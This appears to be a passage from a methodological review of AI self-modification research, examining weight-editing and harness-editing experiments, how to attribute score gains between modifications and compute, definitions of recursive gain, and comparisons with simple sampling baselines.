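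The Python environment blocks gradient computation, optimizers, loading other models and network access. It also blocks edits to the first and last parts of the model, and edits that only multiply a whole block of weights by a constant, since these could have the same effect as changing how randomly the model picks its words.

Fan and colleagues used two versions of the procedure. In the first, the model alone decided whether to submit an edit. One session ended without an edit. In another, the model compared answers that finished with answers that ran out of tokens, the pieces of text a model produces. It found a direction $u$ in its hidden states that separated the two and weakened what one layer wrote along it:

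$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

If the layer used to add 10 units along $u$, it now added 9.5. Accuracy in the model's own tests rose from 22.4% to 29.6%, but on 490 held-out problems it rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%. The model had used the problems in its own tests to find the edit. Those tests also cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, while the held-out test allowed 16,384, and an edit that helps a model stop sooner raises accuracy more under a tighter limit.

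The second version added a check in which the researchers' software tested each edit on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) adds that two earlier sessions also produced nothing. The best edit raised held-out accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another raised it by 4.0 points, and the third by 0.5, which was not statistically significant.

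The 6.6-point gain looks real. The unedited and edited models each answered all 490 problems eight times, with the same random seeds, in a test the researchers had fixed in advance. If the edit had no true effect, the chance of a difference this large would be below 1 in 100,000, so picking the best of three edits can't explain it. But The Rio Times found no independent replication.

Fan and colleagues also write that over the eight sessions the model "only gets better". This is true of the sequence of submitted models, but each session restarted from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. The gains were 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6, in that order. If the sessions were independent, three different gains would be in rising order by chance one time in six. The experiment therefore shows that this model can sometimes find a good edit to itself, but not whether the edited model would find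 a better one next time.

The best edit simply added 0.5 to the time-step bias in all the layers that use a form of attention that needs less computation. In these layers, the bias helps control how quickly older information fades. After the edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens. On one problem, the unedited model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit, while the edited model stopped and answered correctly.

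Much of the gain therefore seems to come from finishing answers, which a simpler method might also achieve. Software can interrupt the model's reasoning at a set length and make it give an answer. That should help when the model has found the result but can't stop, as in several cases that Fan and colleagues describe. Another option is ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model would answer the 3,000 practice problems and then train on its short correct answers for the few hours that an editing session takes. The main results compare the edited model only with the unedited one, so they don't show whether direct editing is better than either alternative.

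People contributed more than the phrase "by its own reasoning" suggests. The researchers gave the model an opening report with the number of answers that ran out of tokens, and instructed it to make an edit that would reduce this failure. They also supplied a ready-made function for weakening a direction, and the edit in the first version took exactly that form. The simple bias change in the second version depended less on that function.

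### Repairing damage and comparing model sizes

A failed attempt at self-improvement is hard to interpret, because there may have been no good edit to find. Fan and colleagues therefore also created a fault with a known solution. In a copy of the model, they replaced eight rows of one matrix with strong random noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model then had to repair the copy, told only that some values were corrupt.

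The model found that the damaged matrix contained a weight 1,397 times as large as the matrix's typical weight. It capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices, and the copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0%. Capping the damaged matrix alone would have raised accuracy to 55.0%, so the model had found the fault but did further harm by changing healthy matrices. Although the model had tested the repair only on text, the copy also regained 83% of the original accuracy across six image benchmarks.

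This is good evidence that the model diagnosed the fault, but the fault was easy to see once the model compared the right numbers. The researchers needed damage that stood out, because noise less than a third as strong had left accuracy almost unchanged. An engineer who suspected corrupt weights could have written the same scan for extreme values.

Fan and colleagues claim that models gain the ability to edit themselves as they get larger. The smallest model in the family, with 2 billion weights, made no edit. The 4-billion and 9-billion models added random noise to their own weights and could no longer solve problems. The 4-billion model eventually undid its changes, but the 9-billion model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

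The larger model clearly ran better experiments, but the comparison relies on about one session per size, and the conditions differed. All four models had a session with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, and none improved itself there. The 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in the first version only after the researchers lowered the limit to 4,096, which made tests faster and left time for more of them. The smaller models were never run with the lower limit, though it probably would not have helped them much, given how they chose their edits.

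### A much stronger model as the editor

Two weeks earlier, on 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT reported a far larger gain in a blog post. They let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million weights. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Astra could read and change the weights in Python and run up to 50 rounds of tests on practice problems. Astra traced Qwen's repetition to a direction in two layers and changed 131,072 weights (0.016% of the total). Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

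Very little of this gain appears to be new mathematical ability. Before the edit, 93% of answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Only about 7% finished, and nearly the same share of all answers were correct. After the edit, 33.1% reached the limit and about 67% finished. Assuming only finished answers could score, roughly 72% of them were correct. The small model could evidently solve many of these problems already but rarely finished its answers. Its score for following instructions also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%, as one would expect from a repair that affects all kinds of answers.

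The MIT group's comparison case was Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that also scores poorly in mathematics but seldom repeats itself. Astra's best edit raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) reports that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from a single local fault that an edit could remove. Gemma is a different and smaller model than Qwen, so the control is imperfect, but the result fits the view that Astra removed an obstacle in Qwen and taught it no mathematics. A more direct test would draw many answers per problem from the unedited Qwen model and count how many problems it solves at least once.

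The knowledge of how to make the repair came from outside the small model. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, thinks Astra could probably make the repair only because its training included earlier experiments in which people edited models (Hindustan Times, *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*). That is plausible, since researchers had already published methods for removing a direction from a model's weights. Qwen3.5-27B may also have learned the technique from human research, even though Fan and colleagues removed the stronger editor from their experiment.

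Astra's successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia. That is long for such a small model, and ordinary fine-tuning on short, complete solutions could probably remove much of the repetition faster. News accounts of the post include no results for a fine-tuned model, so the advantage of direct editing is unproven here too. Other researchers could run that comparison, since the MIT group released its prompts, code, test results and edited networks, according to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*.

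### Changing the network while it trains

An agent can also intervene during training. *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?*, a blog post by the company doubleAI (6 November 2026), describes an agent that monitors a network as it trains and looks for things the network fails to learn. The agent may then change the data, the training objective, the rule for updating weights or the network's structure. Its most unusual changes are "code layers", short programs that it inserts into the network. Gradient descent still trains the rest of the network, including how much it relies on each program. All the results are doubleAI's own claims.

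The largest reported gain is on CLRS-Text, a benchmark in which models carry out classical algorithms. A network with ordinary training did well on the input sizes in its training data but badly on sizes in between. Code layers raised accuracy at those in-between sizes from 33% to 79%.

doubleAI reports two relevant controls. It trained an ordinary network for twice as long, and this network still failed at the in-between sizes, which makes extra training time an unlikely explanation. In a separate experiment, it compared layers that the agent added during training with the same layers present from the start. The company concludes that the timing matters. This control is well chosen, because it separates the value of a program from the value of adding it at the right moment.

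Neither control accounts for what the agent learned in training. Coding agents are trained on many implementations of classical algorithms, and a program with the right rule will work on any input size. Part of the jump to 79% may therefore come from the agent reproducing algorithms it had already learned. The agent also writes its programs from examples that the network gets wrong. If these included the in-between sizes, a fair baseline would fine-tune the ordinary network on the same examples.

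In most of this work, the agent redesigns a different network. The exception is an experiment in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash modified itself. It added a code layer that reads its hidden states, and its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71%. Such competitions have only a few dozen problems each, so the gain could come from just a handful of problems. The company's summary gives only the scores before and after the change, not scores for a fine-tuned DeepSeek or for the original model with the same extra compute.

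## What it means for a modification to cause a gain

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from 64% to 71% on competition mathematics after it added a code layer to itself. If the code layer caused all seven points, the same model with the same compute and problems but no code layer would still have scored 64%. The score from before the change is only an estimate of that unmeasured score, and a poor one if anything else changed in the meantime.

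### What a score depends on

An agent's score depends on at least five things:

$$S(a,\ c,\ M,\ D,\ E)$$

Here $a$ is the version of the agent, $c$ is the inference compute it may use on each task, $M$ is the foundation model, $D$ is the set of tasks, and $E$ is outside support, such as a stronger model that the agent can ask for help. $S$ is the average over many runs, since the result of any single run depends partly on luck. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) uses nearly the same function but treats the foundation model as part of the agent. Separating the two is convenient for harness edits, which don't change $M$. If an agent edits its own weights, the new weights are the modification and belong in $a$.

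The effect of replacing version $a_0$ with version $a_1$ is then

$$\Delta = S(a_1, c, M, D, E) - S(a_0, c, M, D, E)$$

The two terms differ only in the version, but the effect can still vary with the conditions they share. For example, the edits from the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run produced a far larger gain with o3-mini than with the Claude models, so neither result is the effect of those edits in general.

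Lu illustrates outside support with an invented example. An agent solves 40% of its tasks alone, and a helper fixes half of its failures, which brings the score to 70%. A modification then raises the unaided score to 80%. The helper still fixes half of the failures, so the score with help rises to 90%. The modification adds 40 points without the helper and 20 points with it. The agent learned nothing from the helper in this example, although the drop in the helper's contribution from 30 points to 10 might suggest that it absorbed the helper's knowledge.

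The choice of $a_0$ matters just as much. Lu ran a small experiment in which programs chose questions to ask a teacher, and measured the share of inputs each program could already answer with certainty, averaged over the questioning. After the most common type of input changed, a program that kept revising itself averaged 0.497 and a frozen one averaged 0.094. But a standard method, a simple rule that picked the most informative questions from the current sample, averaged 0.532. It also looked at samples only 768 times per episode, compared with 49,920 for the self-revising program. Revision therefore caused a large gain if $a_0$ is the frozen program, but a small loss if $a_0$ is the simple rule.

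### Inference compute, search compute and human work

The formula includes inference compute because the agent uses it on every task. It omits search compute and human work because they affect the score only through which new version of the agent they produce. If a \$22,000 search and an afternoon of an engineer's work produce identical code, the two agents have the same score.

A modification can cause a real gain even if self-modification was a bad way to get it. To judge the method, a researcher has to compare $a_1$ with the agent that another method would have produced with the same search compute and human work.

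Search compute is a one-time cost, so it matters less the more an agent works. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical framework for comparing systems by the work they need, gives a simple condition for when a new component pays for itself. If it costs $C$ to obtain, saves $\Delta_w$ on each task and costs $\kappa$ per task to maintain, it pays off after $H$ tasks once

$$H(\Delta_w - \kappa) > C$$

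Suppose a search costs \$7,000, as SICA's did, and the new agent achieves the same score for 50 cents less per task (an invented figure), with no upkeep. The search pays for itself after 14,000 tasks, which is a lot for a benchmark but not for a company that runs the agent all day.

### When the agent and its compute both change

Self-modification often changes the agent's code and its inference compute together. The scores below are invented:

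| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 40 | 52 |
| New agent | 46 | 60 |

A researcher tests the old agent at low compute and the new one at high compute, and the score rises from 40 to 60. How we divide this gain between the modification and compute depends on which we change first. If we change the agent first, the score rises to 46, so we credit 6 points to the modification and 14 to compute. If we raise compute first, it rises to 52, so we credit 12 points to compute and 8 to the modification. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, always raise the compute of the old harness first, which here would leave 8 points for everything else.

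One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over both:

$$\text{modification} = \tfrac12\big[(46-40)+(60-52)\big] = 7$$
$$\text{compute} = \tfrac12\big[(52-40)+(60-46)\big] = 13$$

This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among those who produced it. The two shares always add up to the total.

The order matters because the two changes interact. Alone, the modification adds 6 points and the compute adds 12, which makes 18. The other $60-52-46+40=2$ points appear only when both changes are present. The averaged split gives one of these points to each change, which is fair in a sense but doesn't show how the two work together. An interaction can also be negative. If an edit makes the agent recheck its answers, and extra compute allows a second attempt that would catch the same mistakes, the two together add less than the sum of their separate effects.

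Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that two risk factors may interact when researchers compare differences in risk but not ratios, or the other way round. In the invented example, the modification multiplies the score by 1.150 at low compute and 1.154 at high compute, so the interaction almost disappears on a ratio scale. If we count failures, the modification removes 10% of them at low compute and nearly 17% at high compute. Anyone who claims that an edit "works better with more compute" should therefore specify how they measured the improvement.

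Large interactions occur in practice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains in language-model training to two changes: the move from an older type of network to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both improve efficiency more at larger scale. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network stable, helped consistently across model sizes. The Shapley split also depends on which versions one compares. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used it to divide credit among algorithms, compute and data, and the algorithms' share ranged from 25% for one pair of image models to 71% for another.

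The average can be misleading when one change is trivial to make. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses the same averaged split to separate better formatting from better answers, since an answer in the wrong format scores zero. The hyperagents rose from zero to 71% in paper review. Suppose the first agent would have scored 50% with its answers in the right format. If we fix the format first, we credit formatting with 50 points and judgment with 21. If we improve judgment first, we credit judgment with nothing, because no answer counts yet, and formatting with all 71. The averages are 60.5 for formatting and 10.5 for judgment. But anyone could have fixed the format in a few minutes, so it makes more sense to fix the format first and credit judgment with 21 points.

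The same reasoning favours raising compute first. Without the modification, a user could still have given the old agent more compute, so the modification should get credit only for what it adds beyond the gain from extra compute alone. In the example with the four scores, this is 8 points.

With many modifications, even the average takes too many evaluations to compute. Organon made 22 revisions in one run, and a full Shapley split would require scoring every combination of them, about 4.2 million versions. Ahmed and colleagues note that the revisions in a run accumulate and interact. Removing one revision at a time takes only 22 comparisons, but it measures only what each one adds when all the others are present. If two edits each prevent the same crash, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless even though removing both would bring the crash back.

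### When the modification is a better use of compute

Some modifications make an agent use more computation, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents began to make several attempts at a task. One view is that this is a real gain, because the old agent had no way to use the extra attempts. The other view is that the higher score comes from the extra computation, which the agent will need again on every task.

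Plotting score against cost makes the disagreement easier to see. In this invented example, the old agent normally spends \$1 per task and the edited agent spends \$16:

| Cost per task | Old agent | Edited agent |
|---|---|---|
| \$1 | 40 | 40 |
| \$4 | 52 | 54 |
| \$16 | 54 | 70 |

The score rises by 30 points in normal use. One reader might look at the \$1 row, where the edit adds nothing, and attribute all 30 points to the extra spending. Another might look at the \$16 row, where the old agent reaches only 54, and attribute 16 of the points to the edit. If the two columns had been identical, both readers would have to agree that the edit only moved the agent to a more expensive point on the same curve.

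The \$16 row is the right one for judging cause, because it shows what the same money would have achieved without the edit. But a user with only \$1 per task gets no benefit from the edit, so one number can't replace the curve. Sunehag calls such a curve a system's "grasp", meaning the performance it can reach at each work budget, with a fixed limit on the information it receives from outside. One system dominates another if, for every performance level the other reaches, it can reach the same level with no more work. The edited agent dominates here, but curves can cross, and then the better agent depends on the budget.

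The best-known real case involves training by people, not self-modification. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, which its developers had trained to reason at length, with the earlier model he assumes was its starting point. He estimated how Sonnet 3.7 would score if it used as few tokens as the earlier model, and attributed the rest of its gain to longer reasoning.

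| Benchmark | Gain with equal tokens | Further gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

The training made the model's reasoning on the MATH problems up to 30 times as long, at about 30 times the cost. Ord concludes that longer reasoning produced most of the gains. He made his equal-token estimates by fitting a straight line to a few points, but he reports that a curve that levels off leads to the same conclusion.

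Ord's calculation changes the model first and the compute second, as in the \$1 row, so it credits the whole interaction to longer reasoning. Calculating in the other order would require the earlier model's score with 30 times as many tokens, which his data don't include. If the earlier model couldn't have used the extra tokens at all, raising compute first would credit the training with all 34 points on MATH. That is probably too generous, since even a model without this training can write many answers and take the most common one. The training's share on this benchmark could therefore be between 6 and 34 points, depending on what the earlier model could do with the tokens and which change comes first. Ord is right that users have to keep paying for most of this gain, but that doesn't show that the training caused only a small part of it.

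Cost per task can also rise because the tasks are bigger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes dividing an AI system's cost by what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose one model spends \$2 on a task that a person would do for \$100, and its successor spends \$20 on a task that a person would do for \$1,000. The successor costs ten times as much per task but still 2% of the human price, so its success doesn't come from spending more relative to the size of the task. The essay's curves use made-up data, but a separate Redwood Research analysis estimates the actual cost at roughly 3% of the human price for tasks that frontier models complete half the time, with no increase as models improved.

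Even on a fixed benchmark, a better agent may have a higher average cost without wasting anything, because it works on hard tasks until it succeeds, while a weak agent gives up early. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem for SelfSearch by comparing costs only on tasks that both versions solved.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* raises a different objection to Ord. It argues that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so an expensive gain may soon be cheap. That is a good reason not to dismiss such gains, but it is not evidence about what caused them.

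We can also express an improvement as how much more compute the old system would need to match the new one. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calls this the compute-equivalent gain and estimates it at around a factor of ten in training compute for early reasoning models on three benchmarks. For inference compute, the calculation works only while the old agent keeps improving as its budget grows. In the invented table, raising the old agent's budget from \$4 to \$16 adds only two points, so it may not reach 70 at any budget.

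### What it means for an improver to improve

So far the score has measured how well an agent solves tasks. To measure a recursive gain, we need to score the improver instead. Lu proposes judging an improver by the agents it produces under matched improvement budgets. The improvers must start from the same agent, with access to the same resources and under the same test conditions. In symbols, if $I(a_0,B)$ is the agent that improver $I$ makes from $a_0$ with budget $B$, the gain from replacing improver $I_0$ with $I_1$ is

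$$R = \mathbb E\big[S(I_1(a_0,B))\big] - \mathbb E\big[S(I_0(a_0,B))\big]$$

with compute, model, tasks and support the same in both terms. The budget includes the cost of searching and testing. It also includes the cost of discovering and checking the new improver, which is easy to leave out. Lu recommends testing on fresh tasks and recording any abilities that get worse, since an agent may gain one skill by losing another.

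Sunehag's definition, which he calls positive recursive gain, starts each improver from its own current state. It has two conditions. The earlier system, or producer, must have helped to create the later one, its successor. The successor must then be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. The condition for less work is

$$w_{r_{t+1}}(q,\lambda) < w_{r_t}(q,\lambda)$$

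where $r_t$ is the producer, $r_{t+1}$ is the successor, and $w$ is the least work with which a system can achieve an improvement of size $q$ over itself. The limit $\lambda$ restricts how much information it may receive from outside. Without that limit, a person could supply a good hint and the successor would look more efficient.

Sunehag measures each improvement relative to the system that makes it, because a fixed target gets closer as scores rise. An agent that scores 50 needs less improvement to reach 60 than one that scores 40, even if it is no better at making improvements.

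The two definitions can disagree. Suppose each improver gets \$1,000, again with invented numbers:

| Improver | Starting score | Final score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| New | 40 | 54 | 14 |
| New | 50 | 57 | 7 |

The new improver is better by Lu's standard because it gets four more points out of the same starting agent. It shows no positive recursive gain by Sunehag's standard, if a point counts the same at either level, because it starts from an agent at 50, where the easy improvements have already been made, and adds only 7 points for the money that used to add 10. Lu's comparison is the better test of whether an edit to the improver helped, but a system can pass it repeatedly while its progress slows down. Sunehag's is closer to what people have in mind when they ask whether improvement will speed up.

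Sunehag's definition also limits repeated savings. If work comes in whole steps and an improvement of a given size takes 100 steps, successors can reduce that number at most 99 times. A longer series of recursive gains must involve larger improvements or more information from outside.

### Replacing one component

Sunehag uses a replacement test to check that the producer contributed to its successor. The researcher changes one component of the producer, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the producer creates a different successor. Passing on a file unchanged doesn't count as a contribution. A separate test is necessary to show that an inherited component makes the successor better at improving. For this test, the researcher replaces that component in the successor alone and measures how much work the successor's next improvement takes.

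SICA's file editor would be a good component to test. One could remove it from the version that wrote a given successor and see whether that version still produced the same code. One could then remove it from the successor and see whether the successor's next edit took more resources. The replacement has to be fair, and Sunehag advises keeping the layout and the resources needed for access the same. If the rest of the agent crashes when the editor is missing, the test measures the effect of the crash instead of the editor's contribution, so it would be better to put back the original tool, which overwrites whole files.

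Language models don't produce the same edit every time, which complicates these tests. A single successful run shows only that the least work needed is no more than that run used. Sunehag also compares the budgets that two systems need for the same probability of success. A system that succeeds on one attempt in ten needs 44 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success, while a system that succeeds on four in ten needs 10. Comparing one successful run from each system could easily hide or reverse that difference.

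### Counting human and machine work separately

"Less work" is ambiguous when people and machines share the job. Sunehag therefore defines two quantities for an improvement of a given size. One is the least human work that can achieve it when machine work stays below a cap, and the other is the least machine work that can achieve it when human work stays below a cap. The caps must be the same for both systems in a comparison.

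The amounts of human work and machine work needed for an improvement can move in opposite directions. Suppose an improvement takes 40 hours of a researcher's time and 100 hours of computing on a graphics processor (GPU). For the next system, a comparable improvement takes 10 researcher hours and 400 GPU-hours. This is a recursive gain when measured in human work, but a loss when measured in machine work.

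Whether development gets faster depends on which resource is holding it up. If human and machine work can fully overlap, the time an improvement takes is

$$\max\left(\frac{h}{\theta_h},\ \frac{m}{\theta_m}\right)$$

where $h$ and $m$ are the amounts of human and machine work, and $\theta_h$ and $\theta_m$ are the amounts available per day. With 8 researcher hours and 100 GPU-hours a day, the first improvement takes five days because of the researcher, and the second takes four days because of the machines. If a third needed 5 researcher hours and 800 GPU-hours, it would take eight days. Human work would have fallen again, but progress would have slowed.

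The totals also depend on whose work counts. Lenat's regular sessions with EURISKO belong in the human total because they took place during the run. In Sunehag's accounting, work finished before the run, such as training the foundation model, is part of the initial conditions. That is reasonable as long as both systems start with the same model. If the successor gets a newer one, the work of that model's developers affects the comparison but is missing from both totals.

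## Comparing self-modification with simpler uses of the same compute

The money that pays for self-modification could pay for something simpler. Suppose a researcher can afford five attempts at every task in a benchmark. There are at least four ways to use them:

- Independent sampling: run the unmodified agent five times on each task and choose one of the answers.
- Sequential refinement: let the agent attempt the task once and then revise its work four times.
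- A longer run: give the agent a single attempt with five times the usual limit on time or tokens.
- Evolution of shared code: run the agent once on every task, edit its code in light of the results, and repeat with each new version.

Only self-modification produces a new agent that people can use on other tasks. But if a simpler method raises the score as much for the same money, the agent's edits to itself have no advantage on the tasks tested.

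Independent sampling is a strong baseline. If an agent solves a task 30% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed with probability $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. Someone still has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy with a reliable test and much harder without one. Sequential refinement lets the agent learn from a failure, but it can also carry a mistake from one attempt into the next. A longer run helps mainly when the usual limit would stop the agent before it finishes.

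### Four methods with five attempts each

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared independent sampling, sequential refinement, harness evolution and harness scaling on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. In harness evolution, the improver edited one harness for all the tasks. In harness scaling, it edited a separate harness for each task between attempts at that task. Each method used the same model for solving and editing, started from the same harness with a single shell tool, and had five attempts per task.

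The table gives averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the first column, the agents had to judge their own work. In the second, they learned whether each attempt had passed the benchmark's tests, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Independent sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
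| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, evolving a shared harness did slightly worse than leaving it alone. GPT-5.4 lost the most, falling from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, all the methods did much better than a single attempt, but harness evolution came last, mostly because of GPT-5.4 mini, which solved 64.6% of the tasks with harness evolution and 74.1% with independent sampling. With GPT-5.4, harness evolution was slightly ahead, at 89.3% against 87.1%.

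Wang and colleagues also report single-attempt scores with tests, on which independent sampling gets 82.0% and harness evolution gets 69.7%. This comparison unfairly favors sampling, because its score is the same as its five-attempt score for every model and so must already include picking the attempt that passed.

It matters more whether the search produces gains that carry over to new tasks. Wang and colleagues distinguish test-time discovery, such as finding a solution to one task on the fifth attempt, from reusable harness improvement, which should also help with other tasks. A score on the tasks used for the search mixes the two, so they ran harness evolution again with 45 tasks to guide the edits, 10 to choose the best version and 34 for the final test. The average score on the final 34 was 63.2% both before and after. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4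 mini lost 1.4 points. The gain and the loss each amount to about one attempt in 68.

The edits were sensible. The shared harness gained rules such as producing required files early and rechecking the task's constraints before finishing. The task-specific harnesses mostly stored individual fixes, such as which version of a proof assistant to install. A capable agent could often rediscover such a fix in a single attempt, so storing it saved time but made few new tasks solvable.

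The budget counts attempts at tasks but not the compute used to edit the harness. The harness methods therefore had somewhat more compute than their rivals and still did not beat them. But five rounds is a short search compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80. When Wang and colleagues doubled the number of attempts to ten with Opus 4.6, the held-out score still didn't improve (63.3% before, 63.0% after), but that is also a short search. They also tested only one harness-evolution system, with its search for existing harnesses switched off. The results are evidence against brief harness searches with strong models on this benchmark and should not be extended to self-modification in general.

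### Held-out gains under a fixed limit

*Self-Harness* reports much better results with a similar method. The model groups its failures by cause and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. The outer loop tests every edit on two sets of tasks and keeps it only if neither score falls and at least one rises. The model sees its attempts at the first set but never those at the second, which the paper calls held-out. The scores on this second set rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark:

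| Benchmark | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 23.8% → 38.1% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.8% → 40.9% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | 45.6% → 55.0% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

The researchers set the same limits on token use for the old and new agents, but either could use less than the limit, so their actual use may have differed. The main text gives no token counts, and we can't tell from the edits which agents used more. One edit interrupts MiniMax after 50 tool calls and tells it to change course, which probably saves tokens. The edits for SWE-bench make agents check their patches more thoroughly, which probably uses more. The main text also has no sampling baseline and doesn't count the compute used in the search that produced the new agents.

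Even so, repeated sampling is unlikely to explain most of these gains, because the scores are based on single attempts. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, choosing among five attempts without tests added about four points. Eight of the nine gains here are larger, although the models are different. A more serious worry is that edits were kept or discarded based on their scores on the "held-out" tasks, so those tasks were not a separate final test.

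The two studies may have reached different results partly because their agents started from different levels. With a minimal harness, the models in the first study already solved 57% to 76% of the terminal tasks. Those in *Self-Harness* solved 18% to 46%, and they made basic mistakes that a short instruction could prevent. Qwen, for example, repeated failed commands and once deleted the file it had to deliver. *Self-Harness* doesn't include a compute-matched run of independent sampling, which would show how much the edits help these weaker models.

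### Games in which editing helped more than retrying

Wang and colleagues also suspected that a better harness could do little to raise scores on Terminal-Bench, so they turned to the long games in ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. They compared a fixed harness with two versions that the agent could edit as it played. All three started from a well-engineered harness and had a limit of 2,000 actions per game. The table gives average scores over the 25 public games.

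| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Agent can edit its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Agent can also write tools, skills and automatic rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

In one game, Terra misjudged the size of the symbols on the screen. With editable memory alone, it finished one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions.

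This is some of the best evidence in favour of self-modification, because the starting harness was already strong and the extra gain appeared when the agent could edit more of it. However, the methods had equal numbers of game actions, not equal compute. For each level, the score is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{agent}}}\right)^2\right)$$

where $a_{\text{human}}$ and $a_{\text{agent}}$ are the numbers of actions that a person and the agent took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets only 0.25. Reasoning is free, and so is running a tool that only inspects the screen. The agents ran their own tools 132 times per game with Opus and 197 times with Terra, so part of the gain may come from replacing actions that count with computation that doesn't. The number of levels completed rose by less than the score, from 4.5 to 6.2 per game with Opus and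 from 3.5 to 4.8 with Terra, out of an average of 7.3.

A second set of games, from the EdgeBench benchmark, gives a stricter comparison because each method had 12 hours in total. The agents started from Claude Code and Codex. Editing the harness raised the average over five games from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, though three of the ten individual results were lower with editing. The advantage is smaller than on ARC-AGI-3 but more convincing, because editing left less time for playing.

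In both sets of games, the agent adapted its harness to one game. These gains are good evidence that self-modification can be a better use of a budget than repeated attempts with a fixed harness, but they don't show that the edited harness would help in another game.

### Sampling against evolutionary search

Simple sampling has also done well in code evolution, a related field. Systems such as ShinkaEvolve repeatedly rewrite candidate solutions to one problem. They are not self-modifying agents, because the system doing the search stays the same. But the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors use the same kind of loop to rewrite an agent's code. If the loop adds little over simple sampling in code evolution, we should at least check that it adds something for self-modifying agents.

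*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared three methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of \$20 each. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open-source system. The second asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for many independent programs and kept the best. The third generated a batch of programs, showed the model a random few of those that ran, asked for another batch, and repeated this for a few generations. It never favoured the better programs.

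Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. When the task was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions, both sampling methods reached 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. ShinkaEvolve clearly won on the second autocorrelation inequality, scoring 0.8955 against 0.8795 for the better of the other two methods. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so these results can't establish that sampling is better, but they do show that an elaborate search is often unnecessary at this budget. Sampling took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

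People's choices before the search mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing 26 circles into a square contains expert hints about good arrangements. It reached its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, all three methods improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

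In an experiment closer to self-modification, they searched for harnesses that solve problems from the AIME mathematics competition. On the test problems, every harness that the automated methods found did worse than a simple hand-written one that takes a majority vote over five or ten answers.

These results also affect how to interpret Organon's lead over ShinkaEvolve and two other search methods, since none of the three is a simple sampling baseline. If repeated sampling can match ShinkaEvolve, it might also come closer to Organon than those comparisons suggest.

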